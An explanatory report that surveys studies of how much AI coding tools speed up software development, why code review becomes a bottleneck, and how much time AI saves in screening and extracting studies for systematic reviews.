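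As in the first trial, AI helped more where developers expected it to. But this is weak evidence, because TFD tried several cut-offs, chose one that tended to produce a large difference, and did not calculate how uncertain the results were.

TFD's rough guess is that the overall speedup would be about 20% if half of the tasks and developers were missing from the experiment and resembled those with the largest observed gains. Half is probably too high, because METR's figure of 30% to 50% refers to developers who withheld some tasks, and METR believes that only a minority of tasks were affected. But the withheld tasks, like the one that would take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI, could have had much larger gains than any in the data. The 20% therefore illustrates how much selection could matter and is not a corrected estimate.

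### Earlier trials inside companies

Company trials of older tools had found gains. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. In 2022 and 2023, the companies gave randomly chosen developers or teams access to Copilot, which at the time only completed code. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests per week (95% confidence interval about 6% to 46%).

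Many people who received access did not use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and further emails raised the share to 42.5%. Cui and colleagues therefore scaled up the difference between the groups to estimate the effect on people who adopted Copilot because of the offer. For example, if an offer makes 40% of a group use a tool and raises the whole group's output by 10%, the gain among those users is 25%. This assumes that the offer has no effect on people who ignore it. In the early months at Microsoft and Accenture, the estimated effect of access alone was a 4.7% increase in pull requests, which could easily be due to chance.

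The estimated gains also differed between companies, at 27% for Microsoft, 18% for Accenture and 54% for the manufacturer, but only Microsoft's was clearly above zero. Accenture had abandoned an earlier experiment after laying off 42% of the participants. The incomplete data from that experiment suggest a 39% fall in pull requests, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a large gain. Including this experiment lowers the combined estimate from 26% to 21%.

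Cui and colleagues found that three measures of output rose by 27% to 39% among Microsoft developers with shorter service and by 8% to 13% among those with longer service. The difference could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that people who know their code gain less. Length of service is only a rough measure of familiarity with the code, because a long-serving employee may have just moved to a new project.

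*How much does AI impact development speed?* reports a Google trial from the summer of 2024 in which all the engineers did the same task. They had to add a logging service to ten files containing 474 lines of code, which they had not seen before. Those with AI had tools that completed code, adjusted pasted code and made short edits from written instructions. They took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for the others. After adjustment for differences between the engineers, the estimated time saving was 21%, with an interval from 40% less time to 3% more. Senior engineers gained more, but chance could easily account for the difference.

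### How the results can fit together

The trials differ in several ways at once, so no single comparison between them isolates the effect of familiarity.

| Trial | Tools | People and work | Measure | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete, 2022–2023 | Employees doing their regular work at three companies | Pull requests per week | 26% more |
| *How much does AI impact development speed?* | Autocomplete and short edits, 2024 | Google engineers doing a set task in unfamiliar code | Time on the task | 21% less |
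| Becker and colleagues | Mainly Cursor with Claude, early 2025 | Long-standing contributors to mature projects | Time per task | 19% more |
| METR, returning developers | AI tools from August 2025, including agents | Ten developers from the first trial | Time per task | 18% less |
| METR, new recruits | AI tools from August 2025, including agents | 47 developers on more varied projects | Time per task | 4% less |

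The type of task probably explains part of the gap. All participants in Google's trial and in the web-server trial by Peng and colleagues received instructions and a clear test of success. Google's engineers also had to learn how the code worked, and AI can speed up that learning. The developers in METR's first trial already knew their code and had to meet strict standards for style and documentation.

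Familiarity and project size do not explain everything, though. In METR's follow-up, the new recruits had a smaller estimated gain than the returning developers, even though some of the recruits' projects were smaller and newer. This may be due to chance, to different people and tasks being missing from each group, or to the returning developers' greater practice with AI.

The results also depend on what each study measured. If developers work the same hours and their pull requests stay the same size, 26% more pull requests means about 21% less time on each (1 ÷ 1.26 ≈ 0.79), the same as Google's estimate. But developers can also complete more pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Cui and colleagues argue that each company's habits keep the size fairly stable. METR avoided the problem by having developers define their tasks before the coin flip, but its measure misses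 additional work that people take on when AI makes it quick.

The measured gain from AI tools can also depend on which stage of work is counted. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that AI tools greatly increased the number of commits (saved sets of code changes), but that the gains shrank sharply at later stages of production.

The slowdown in early 2025 came with more capable models than the earlier speedups, so better tools do not automatically bring larger gains. One possible reason is that newer tools attempted more at once. A developer can dismiss a bad autocomplete suggestion in a second, but a bad set of changes across several files can take an hour to understand and undo. Developers should spend less time undoing bad changes as agents become more reliable. Becker and colleagues expected that more reliable AI could speed up even these developers,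 and the follow-up gives some support for this.

### What later experiments could measure

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a later controlled study, coding agents made participants more accurate on a first programming task, but participants understood the code less well and were no more accurate when they had to extend it. They still preferred using the agents. The study did not test people on projects they had maintained for years, but if maintainers come to know less about their code because agents write it, they could save time on each task while gradually losing the knowledge that makes them fast without AI. A trial that times separate tasks over a few months would probably not detect this loss.

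METR is considering several new designs to deal with missing tasks and people. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more developers to work without AI. Giving everyone the same task would stop them from withholding the tasks where AI helps most, but the study would no longer measure work they had chosen in their own projects. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for all their tasks or for none. Developers would then be less selective about which tasks they submit, but even more people might refuse to take part, and METR would need a larger sample to detect the same effect.

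## Does faster coding produce more finished software?

The single-task trials measured time only until the code passed its tests or a pull request was done. To produce finished software, people also have to decide what to build, review the changes, release the program and persuade somebody to use it. If AI mainly speeds up coding, the whole project speeds up by less than the coding does. Two large studies from 2026 measure this difference.

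### Why a gain at one step shrinks

Amdahl's law describes the simplest case. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

*1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)*

Suppose coding takes 30 of a project's 100 hours and becomes five times faster. Coding then takes 6 hours and the whole project takes 76, which makes the project about 1.32 times faster. Coding ten times faster would raise this only to about 1.37. Even if coding took no time, the other 70 hours would remain, so the project would be only about 1.43 times faster.

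The law assumes that people can spend the saved hours on the remaining steps and that those steps do not grow, but neither assumption always holds. A developer who saves 24 hours of coding usually can't approve their own changes, and the colleague who reviews them may now have more code to read.

Economists describe such limits with a constant-elasticity (CES) production function. Let *x* be the amount of code and *e* the human effort at the next step, such as review. The output of that step is

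*y = [αx^ρ + (1 − α)e^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ*

Here *α* is the weight of code in the result, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. When *σ* is close to zero, the scarcer input limits the result. Reviewers who have time for 10 changes a week will approve about 10, whether they receive 12 or 50. When *σ* is 1 or more, enough extra code could make up for any shortage of review.

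If the amount of code grows by a factor *A* while human effort stays the same, output grows by a factor of

*[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)*

where *θ* is the percentage by which output initially rises for each 1% of extra code. At an elasticity of 0.5, this is the same formula as Amdahl's law, with *θ* in place of *p* and *A* in place of *s*. At lower elasticities, the gains are smaller. If *θ* is 0.5, an unlimited amount of code would double output at an elasticity of 0.5 but raise it by only 26% at 0.25.

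### What GitHub developers produced

Demirer and colleagues tested this idea in May 2026 with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for hosting code. They used a matched event study, which aligned developers by the date they adopted an AI tool and followed them before and after it. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because developers who seemed not to use AI in the adopter's own year might have been using it privately.

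The study covers autocomplete, interactive agents that work while the developer watches, and autonomous agents that take a task and return a pull request. The table shows the average change in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the initial experimenting had passed.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
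| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | +30% |

The headline gains in commits reported by Demirer and colleagues, about 40%, 140% and 180%, are running totals across the paper's commits row, and the 30% increase in releases is also a sum. News reports such as Quartz (2026) instead featured a 741% increase in lines of code. The paper compares that with a 20% increase in releases, and both figures are for interactive agents alone. Quartz called these tools conversational assistants, but the paper did not study chatbots as a separate category.

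Adding the columns is a simplification, because the autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025. If the second group already used autocomplete, multiplying the gains would make more sense. That would give 3.3 times as many commits instead of 2.8, but would barely change the figure for releases.

Agents tend to write verbose code, so counting lines exaggerates the gap between the gain in code written and the gain in software released. But interactive agents still increase commits by much more (109%) than releases (20%).

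The percentages are also averages over individuals, so developers who did little before count as much as those who did a lot. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter.

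The release figures cover only the minority of developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption, because a percentage change from zero can't be calculated. They therefore exclude anyone who released their first program because AI made it possible, which could include many researchers with a small tool to share. The gains also varied by tool. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but the estimates for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero, with wide margins of error. Some of this variation may come from differences between the people who chose each tool.

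Developers may try new tools just as they start a busy period, which would make any tool seem to raise output. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same analysis on two tools without AI. Commits showed no lasting rise after developers adopted GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, but rose by about 23% after they adopted Docker, which packages programs so that they run the same way on different computers. Some of that rise may come from Docker helping people work, so the bias is probably smaller than 23%, and much too small to explain the 109% rise for interactive agents.

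### How strongly people limit the output

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines. They started from the measured rise in lines and applied the growth formula five times, once for each later stage. The best fit was a *θ* of about 0.75 and an elasticity of about 0.25. These values give the following gains.

| Stage | Measured gain | Gain from the formula |
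|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

The same formula implies that even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%, and autocomplete had already achieved nearly all of that gain. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so they must also have helped with later steps, such as review, where they can summarise changes. Demirer and colleagues draw the same conclusion from files, commits and pull requests, where the gains from agents were far larger than the model predicts for a tool that only writes lines of code.

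The exact value of 0.25 is not very reliable, because it comes from fitting two parameters to five measurements. The fit also assumes that every stage works alike and that people do not move their effort from writing code to later stages. Demirer and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. A blogger who reviewed their paper objects that software development is not a production line, since a single commit routinely changes fifty files. Autonomous agents also break the pattern of steadily shrinking gains, because they open pull requests themselves and increased those more than commits. But the finding that gains are smaller for releases than for code does not depend on the fitted model, and it holds for both tools whose effect on releases the study could measure.

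### More apps but no more use

A release is worth little if nobody uses it, so Demirer and colleagues also counted new programs in app stores. On Apple's App Store, new apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026, though that rise began before agents were common. On Google Play, the number of new apps recovered somewhat after a long decline. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

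Total use did not rise with the number of apps. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. These totals stayed roughly level on the Apple and Google stores and kept falling on Chrome's. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no more time to look for new apps than before. The data cover little more than a year of agent use and can't distinguish between these explanations. Ratings and downloads also don't cover programs that people write for themselves or their laboratories, which may save their few users many hours without ever appearing in a store.

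### What several hundred firms finished

The GitHub data come from public projects and leave out most software that companies write for themselves or sell. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) examined companies, using records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The records include code and tasks from Jira, a program where teams list the features and fixes they plan. Jira calls each task an issue, and Chen and Stratton count an issue as resolved once the work is in use.

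Chen and Stratton used a difference-in-differences design based on when each firm adopted AI tools. In the 4 August 2026 version of their paper, adopting coding agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Older AI assistants had much smaller effects. Resolved issues rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the rise could be due to chance, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12%. There was no clear rise either in resolved epics, which are whole projects or features in Jira.

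These gains in code are far smaller than those on GitHub, partly because Chen and Stratton count a firm as an adopter even if many of its engineers rarely use the tool. Demirer and colleagues instead follow individuals who started using it, and their averages give more weight to people who had written little code before.

Firms could also benefit by producing the same software with fewer people. In the August version, Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff. For engineers, they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a moderate cut in engineering teams remains possible.

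Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that the paper's revised version of 14 November 2026 shows larger gains than the original, including a borderline increase in resolved issues.

| | Version of 4 August 2026 | Version of 14 November 2026, according to Woodruff |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Period | January 2021 to March 2026 | January 2021 to August 2026 |
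| Recorded work events | About 300 million | 445 million |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant rise | +13.7%, borderline |
| Time to approval | Longer | +56.1% |

Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast episode about the study, gives the same number of firms for the later data and a count of 720,542 developers.

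The new estimate for resolved issues is slightly above the 12% that the August version had ruled out. The five extra months of data probably explain part of the change, because agents improved during that time. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude Code's effect on commits grew sharply after the release of a stronger model in late 2025. But the set of firms also changed, so the higher figure cannot be confidently attributed to better agents. Headlines from October 2026 saying that agents produce no more software are based on the August version and are out of date. Both versions show a gap between code and finished work, which Jellyfish had already described when announcing a preliminary version with 100,000 engineers at 500 companies.

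### Code review as a bottleneck

Chen and Stratton identify pull request review as the bottleneck for firms that use agents. A junior engineer told them about a project where only one senior colleague could approve changes, and that colleague had time to look at the junior's work about once a week.

According to Woodruff, the November version finds that after a firm adopts agents, pull requests wait 59.9% longer for a reviewer, reviews take 58.5% longer, and reviewers write 38.6% more comments per change. In a GitLab survey of 1,528 software professionals, reported by IT Brew, 85% said that AI had shifted the bottleneck away from writing code.

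More pull requests can lengthen the wait for review even if each one is as good as before. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from submission to approval is 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals). If a reviewer can handle ten pull requests a day and receives five, approval takes 0.2 days on average. If arrivals rise by 35.7%, as in the November version, the average becomes 0.31 days, an increase of about 55%.

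This resembles the measured delay, but volume is probably not the only cause, because a longer queue does not explain why reviewers write more comments on each change. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the August version, reviewers asked for nearly twice as many changes per pull request, although pull requests did not get bigger. This suggests the drafts had become worse. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of them, but 45.1% of the accepted ones needed further changes. Human-written pull requests often need changes too, so this figure does not show that the agent's work was worse.

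A firm can finish just as much software when approvals take longer. If every change takes 1.6 days to approve instead of one, the same number still gets through each month, but each arrives later. Finished output falls behind coding if the queue keeps growing, if developers sit idle while they wait, or if each finished task takes more pull requests. The November figures suggest the third cause. Firms made 35.7% more pull requests but resolved only 13.7% more issues, which is about 19% more pull requests per resolved issue (1.357 ÷ 1.137 ≈ 1.19). Some of the extra pull requests may have fixed earlier changes, and others may have been abandoned or contained work that wasn't listed in Jira.

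### Who does the checking

Some of the time that agents save their users becomes review work for other people. Woodruff reports that, in the November version, Chen and Stratton estimate a 22.7% fall in the labour firms spend on coding and a 43.4% rise in the labour they spend on review. For a hypothetical developer who used to code for 20 hours a week and review for 10, that would mean about 15.5 hours of coding and 14.3 of review, so the extra review would take up nearly all of the time saved on coding. Trials that time only the person who writes a change don't measure this extra review.

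Pull requests also rose by 35.7%, so review labour per pull request grew by only about 6%. Reviewers therefore do not seem to read each change much more thoroughly, and most of the extra delay is probably waiting, including the time a change spends going back and forth between author and reviewer. This calculation is rough because the labour figures are estimates.

Hiring more reviewers would not quickly remove the bottleneck. Woodruff reports that 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code, and a new employee needs months to learn a large program. Demirer says in an MIT Sloan article that AI tools can take over a step as long as it does not depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Review often requires such knowledge. The developers in METR's first trial, for example, knew unwritten reasons for particular lines of code.

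AI can also review code. Of the firms in the November version, 79.1% had adopted tools for this, but people still did most of the reviewing. Jellyfish compared its own developers who used Bugbot, an AI review tool, with those who did not. Users completed about twice as many pull requests, and reviewers requested 39% fewer changes from them. But their pull requests took a median of 17.8 hours to go through, against 5.5 hours for the others. Jellyfish attributes the longer times to the greater number of changes competing for human reviewers. The comparison is weak evidence about the effects of AI review elsewhere, because it covers a single company whose developers chose whether to use the tool.

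Some of the delay may also come from new rules. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed said their company began requiring a senior colleague to approve AI-generated code after such code caused outages. If many firms did the same, review would slow down even if the number and quality of pull requests stayed the same. Automatic checks can also become a bottleneck, and an O'Reilly article describes build and test systems that have trouble keeping up with the amount of new code.

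### Is slow review catching errors?

Woodruff argues that the bottleneck is a working safeguard, because reviewers receive more code, some of it worse, and send the bad parts back before customers see them. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents, which supports this view. Woodruff had expected teams to approve AI-written code without reading it properly, but withdrew that claim after seeing the results.

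If this is right, skipping review would mostly pass the errors on to users. But a pull request doesn't become safer by waiting three days for someone to open it.

Bug reports are also a limited measure of quality. Woodruff notes that they differ from outages, on which the paper has no data, and that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. According to *AI Is still making code worse*, the GitHub projects whose code became more complex after their teams adopted Cursor gained speed only briefly. Such technical debt may not lead to bug reports until much later, if at all.

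### How good are the measures?

Resolved issues and releases are imperfect measures of output. If AI lets a team put twice as much work into each issue, the number of resolved issues won't reflect the gain. Chen and Stratton checked for this by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and they found no change in the average predicted time. Such a model may not detect better design or more thorough tests. Releases are harder to interpret, because a team that publishes a new version on the first of each month will do so regardless of how much each version contains. The 20% rise in releases could therefore understate how much more software people finished.

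Counts of releases and resolved issues can also overstate how much useful software a team finishes. A release may contain only a small repair to the previous one, and a resolved issue may have mattered to nobody. O'Reilly's article warns that people now build things that weren't important enough to build before, and that these still take up reviewers' time.

Neither study assigned the tools at random. Chen and Stratton assume that early and late adopters would otherwise have changed in the same way, and they argue that adoption dates depended largely on how long each firm's security checks, legal approval and pilot projects took. But a firm might buy agents just as it begins a major expansion, which would lead it to write more code and resolve more issues even without AI. This would inflate both figures, so the gap between them is more trustworthy than either figure alone. That does not hold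 if the firm's new projects take many months, because its code would increase well before its resolved issues did.

### What could narrow the gap

Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. Woodruff reports that in their simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does. These figures depend on a model of how firms work and on guesses about future tools, so they mainly show how much output depends on the speed of review.

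Woodruff worries that such numbers will tempt managers to make review look faster by approving more changes automatically or setting targets for approval time. These shortcuts would reduce approval times just as better tests or smaller changes would, and a firm might need months to notice the difference. Measuring only review speed would therefore repeat the mistake of measuring only coding speed.

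This is much less of a problem for small projects. *Agentic Code Review* contrasts a side project that a dozen people will run with a ten-year-old business system that a team must maintain, and argues that most advice about review fits only one of them. A researcher who builds a prototype alone needs nobody's approval and may never release it, so they should keep more of the time saved on coding. They still have to decide what to build and check the results, and by Amdahl's law, these steps take up a larger share of the work as coding gets faster. In the 100-hour project, everything other than coding took 70% of the time before the speedup and 92% after it.

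## How much work does AI save in finding, screening and extracting studies?

A systematic review is a literature review that tries to find and combine every study on a question, following rules set in advance. As in software projects, the time AI saves on the whole job depends on how long each step takes. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) estimates these times for an Imperial College London group's reviews of diseases such as Ebola and Zika. In an average review, people spend about 114 hours screening 9,132 titles and abstracts, 73 hours screening 1,102 full texts and 198 hours extracting data from 395 articles.

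Extraction takes about half of these 385 hours, although fewer than one article in twenty reaches that step. Screening titles and abstracts takes 30%, so a tool that did it instantly would shorten the work by only that much. Research on time savings has nevertheless concentrated on this screening. Bobrowska, Murton and colleagues, in *How Much Time Does Artificial Intelligence Really Save in Evidence Synthesis?*, looked for studies up to June 2025 and found 56 that reported time or workload saved. Of these, 45 dealt with screening titles and abstracts and only two with extraction.

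### Searching

In a conventional search, a reviewer turns the question into keywords joined by AND and OR, runs the query in several databases and removes duplicates. A language model can draft the query, and ordinary software can run it. The reviewer still has to check that the query covers the terms other researchers use, for example by testing whether it returns papers already known to be relevant. Bobrowska and colleagues found only one study of how much time AI saves in writing a search strategy.

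Getting the papers can also take time. AgentSLR, the automated system tested in the study of disease reviews, downloads only articles that are free to read. It could match only 27% of the group's 60,233 records to a free article, so someone with library access would have to fetch the rest.

A model can also search from a description instead of keywords, which helps when another field uses different words for the same idea. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) includes a case study by the mathematician Nikita Zhivotovskiy, whose team had proved a theorem about covering a convex set with a small number of points. The team asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for similar results, and after eight minutes it pointed to a paper from 2000 on optimization with several competing goals. The paper looked so unrelated that the team could have taken it for a mistake. They had to work through its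 proof to see that it contained a closely related result, which they then used to extend their theorem. Without the model, they would have had to ask several experts and hope that one knew of the connection.

### Two ways to screen

Active learning tools rank records by how likely they are to be relevant. A reviewer labels a few records, the tool uses those labels to update its ranking and choose which records to show next, and the cycle repeats. If the ranking is good, most relevant records appear early and the reviewer can stop before the end. ASReview is a widely known tool of this kind. A person reads every record that moves to the next stage, so the main risk is stopping too soon, since nobody knows how many relevant records are left.

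Direct screening by a language model needs no labelled examples. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (Godhwani and Benrimoh, 2025) describes a program in which the user uploads a table of titles and abstracts and enters the review's criteria. For each abstract, the model goes through the criteria in a fixed order, then returns a decision to include or exclude and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A second model can confirm or correct the first one's decision.

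Godhwani and Benrimoh tested OLIVER on two reviews that people had already screened. In the smaller one, with 821 abstracts, several models found most of the studies included in the final review but also kept many irrelevant ones. In the larger one, only 71 of 7,741 abstracts belonged in the final review, and most models missed many of them. A single model's confidence scores were a poor guide to whether its decisions were right, so a reviewer could not safely check only the uncertain ones. Adding a second model made the scores more reliable but raised recall only modestly.

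### Measuring what a screening tool saves

A tool that discards everything saves the most reading, so measures of screening must also count what it loses. Besides recall (the share of relevant records kept), reviewers look at precision, the share of kept records that are relevant. Low precision means more full texts to read later. A third measure combines the reading avoided with the studies lost:

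*work saved over sampling = (records not read ÷ all records) − (1 − recall)*

If a tool discards 3,500 of 5,000 records and loses 5 of the 100 relevant ones, its recall is 95%. It keeps 1,500 records, of which 95 are relevant, so its precision is about 6%, compared with 2% in the full set. Work saved over sampling is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. The formula subtracts 0.05 because a reviewer who accepts losing 5% of the relevant studies could skip a random 5% of the records without any tool.

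According to Godhwani and Benrimoh, an experienced reviewer needs an average of 30 seconds per abstract. At that speed, one person would have taken about 29 hours to read the 3,500 discarded records. Skipping 5% at random would have saved two of those hours, so only the other 27 are attributable to the tool. Many reviews require two people to screen every record, which would double these hours.

The reviewer can test the tool by reading 500 of the discarded records, chosen at random, which takes about four hours. This check has about a 46% chance of finding none of the five lost studies, calculated as (3,000 ÷ 3,500)^5. Finding none is also weak evidence that few are missing. If the tool had lost 19 relevant studies, recall would be only 83% (95 ÷ 114), but the check would still find none about 5% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, the reviewer would have to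 read almost 1,600 discarded records, which would take about 13 hours, nearly half of the reading time saved.

### Comparing people and models on the same records

Human screeners also miss studies. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared people with language models on a scoping review, which maps the existing research on a broad topic. The topic was how people interpret each other's gaze, which is hard to screen for because many studies track eye movements without examining what a look means to another person.

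The review lead screened all 1,131 titles and abstracts, and four trained student assistants divided the same records among themselves. Three models, one from OpenAI and two from Google, screened the full set seven times in total. In most runs, a model received about 100 records per conversation, but in two it received all 1,131 at once. The reviewers later confirmed that 316 records met the criteria. The table shows selected results, including some for pairs of screeners, where a record went forward if either one kept it.

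| Who screened | Records kept | Eligible studies found (of 316) |
|---|---|---|
| Review lead | 42% | 262 |
| Four assistants | 45% | 260 |
| GPT-5.4, batches of about 100 | 44% | 261 |
| GPT-5.4, all records at once | 35% | 211 |
| Gemini 3.1, batches of about 100 | 57% | 265 |
| Lead and assistants | 57% | 310 |
| Lead and GPT-5.4 in batches | 57% | 307 |
| Two runs of GPT-5.4 in batches | 48% | 276 |

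GPT-5.4 performed about as well as either the lead or the assistants when it worked in batches. When it received all the records at once, it discarded more of them but missed a third of the eligible studies, so its work saved over sampling was about 0.32 instead of 0.39.

If GPT-5.4 had replaced the assistants as the second screener, the lead would have lost three more eligible studies and had almost the same number of full texts to read. The assistants logged 1,628 minutes of screening, about 27 hours. Figalová and colleagues estimate that a person spent 12 to 24 minutes operating the model, plus about five minutes merging the results. They made these estimates afterwards, without a log, and left out the time spent developing the instructions.

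A second run of the same model was a much poorer check than a second person. Both GPT-5.4 runs missed the same 40 eligible studies, whereas only six were missed by both the lead and the assistants. The runs also disagreed on 94 records, including 29 eligible studies that only one run kept. A team that repeated its screening with the same model and instructions would therefore get a somewhat different review.

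The recall figures are probably too high for both people and models. The reviewers looked at a full text only if the lead, the assistants or one of two selected model runs had kept the record, so an eligible study that all four discarded was not counted as missed. One of the later runs kept 13 records that all four had discarded, and two of those might have been eligible. The lead also judged all the full texts alone, so if the lead misunderstood the criteria, the error could have affected both the screening and the standard used to score it.

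### Letting a tool exclude records

The largest savings come from letting a tool exclude records without anyone reading them. The HEDCO Institute, an education research centre at the University of Oregon, does this in three reviews that it updates regularly. Trevino explains in *Harnessing AI to accelerate screening in systematic reviews* that the institute uses a classifier, not a generative model, and trained it on the institute's own earlier screening decisions. The classifier scores each new record from 0 to 1 for how likely the reviewers would be to keep it.

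The team compared the scores with its past decisions and set four rules. The tool drops records that score below 0.1 and keeps those above 0.9. One person and the tool screen records between 0.1 and 0.3, and two people screen the rest. Roughly a third of the new records needed no human screener, a third needed one and a third needed two. That averages one human reading per record instead of two, which matches the institute's report that it cut manual screening by about half. Trevino estimates that the first round of updates saved four weeks.

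Trevino puts the rate of wrongly dropped studies at virtually zero. Among the past decisions, every study the team finally included had scored above 0.3, well above the cutoff for dropping. But a classifier usually does better on the decisions it learned from than on new ones, and people don't read the new records it drops. If researchers begin to describe a topic in new terms, the scores could become less reliable without anyone noticing. The method also requires thousands of earlier decisions, which a researcher starting a new review does not have.

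Faster screening can miss most of the relevant studies. In *Human, AI, or Both?*, Younan, Gao and colleagues screened 4,252 records in three ways. Two people working together took about a minute per abstract and found 64.8% of the relevant records. A person working with AI took 9 to 15 seconds and found 14.3%, while AI alone took about 0.7 seconds and found 39.4%. Recall was so low that people had to rescreen excluded studies. Rereading all of them at a minute each would have cancelled out almost all the time saved.

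Automation was already saving this much time before language models. *How Much Can We Save by Applying Artificial Intelligence in Evidence Synthesis?* (Abogunrin, Muir and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies published up to November 2023, most of which used earlier machine learning or text-processing methods. In 17 of them, automation cut the time by more than half. A team that already uses active learning will therefore gain less from a language model than a comparison with fully manual screening suggests.

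### Extracting data

For extraction, the model receives the text of an article and fills in a form with entries such as the number of participants. The reviewer then has to check that each value is correct and belongs to the right group of patients, and look for values the model missed. The reviewer can check an entry against a single passage, but finding a missing value may require reading the whole article.

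Accuracy varies widely with the information requested. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, found that 73% of AI extractions were accurate on average, 13% were wrong, 5% were incomplete and 8% were missing. The share of wrong extractions rose to 25% for costs, and the AI did not extract everything correctly from any article.

Human extraction is also unreliable, so it is hard to say how good a model has to be. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues, 2026) tested models against data from a review of 536 papers that people had worked on for about a year. Two reviewers had read each paper and agreed on 74% of the entries, and a third settled the rest. GPT-5 matched the final answers 82% of the time, for less than $10 for all the papers, but its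 accuracy ranged from 32% to 100% depending on the question. Two models tended to disagree where their output was poor, so reviewers could check those entries first, though this would not catch errors that both models make.

A few studies timed AI-assisted extraction and included the time people spent checking. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which five experienced reviewers completed 20 tasks on articles about mpox while a web form recorded their time. Tasks took an average of 27.5 minutes with a model's summary and 34.5 without it. After adjustment for differences between people and papers, the saving was 7.9 minutes (95% confidence interval from 17.3 minutes saved to 1.5 minutes lost). The reviewers made no errors in either condition.

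The trial limited how much work AI could save. The model only summarised each article, while the reviewers also had to assess it and propose a clinical action. The model also received only the first 10,000 characters of each article, probably about half of an average one.

In a small study reported in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers extracted data with and without suggestions from LEADS, a specialised model. Each extraction took 83 seconds with the suggestions and 114 without them, a saving of 27%, and accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. The researchers said the suggestions needed checking but helped them find the right place in the paper quickly. The gain in accuracy suggests they did not save time by checking carelessly.

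The saving was larger in *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*. With human review included, extraction took just under 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes less than by hand. Human review took up nearly all of that time. The model needed only 27 seconds, so a faster one would save at most 27 seconds more per study. Making the output easier to check, for example by showing the sentence each number came from, could save much more.

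Larger studies have had trouble measuring time. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary data extraction in real reviews with extraction by Anthropic's Claude that a person then checked. Accuracy was 91% with Claude and 89% without it, but the researchers found it hard to track working time consistently.

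### Twenty hours against 385

According to the study of disease reviews, AgentSLR processed an average review in 20 hours, compared with an estimated 385 hours of human work. The 20 hours come from logs of the system running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The 385 hours are calculated from one researcher's estimates of 30 to 60 seconds per abstract, two to six minutes per full text and a median of 30 minutes per extraction. Using the ends of these ranges instead of their midpoints gives 310 to 460 hours.

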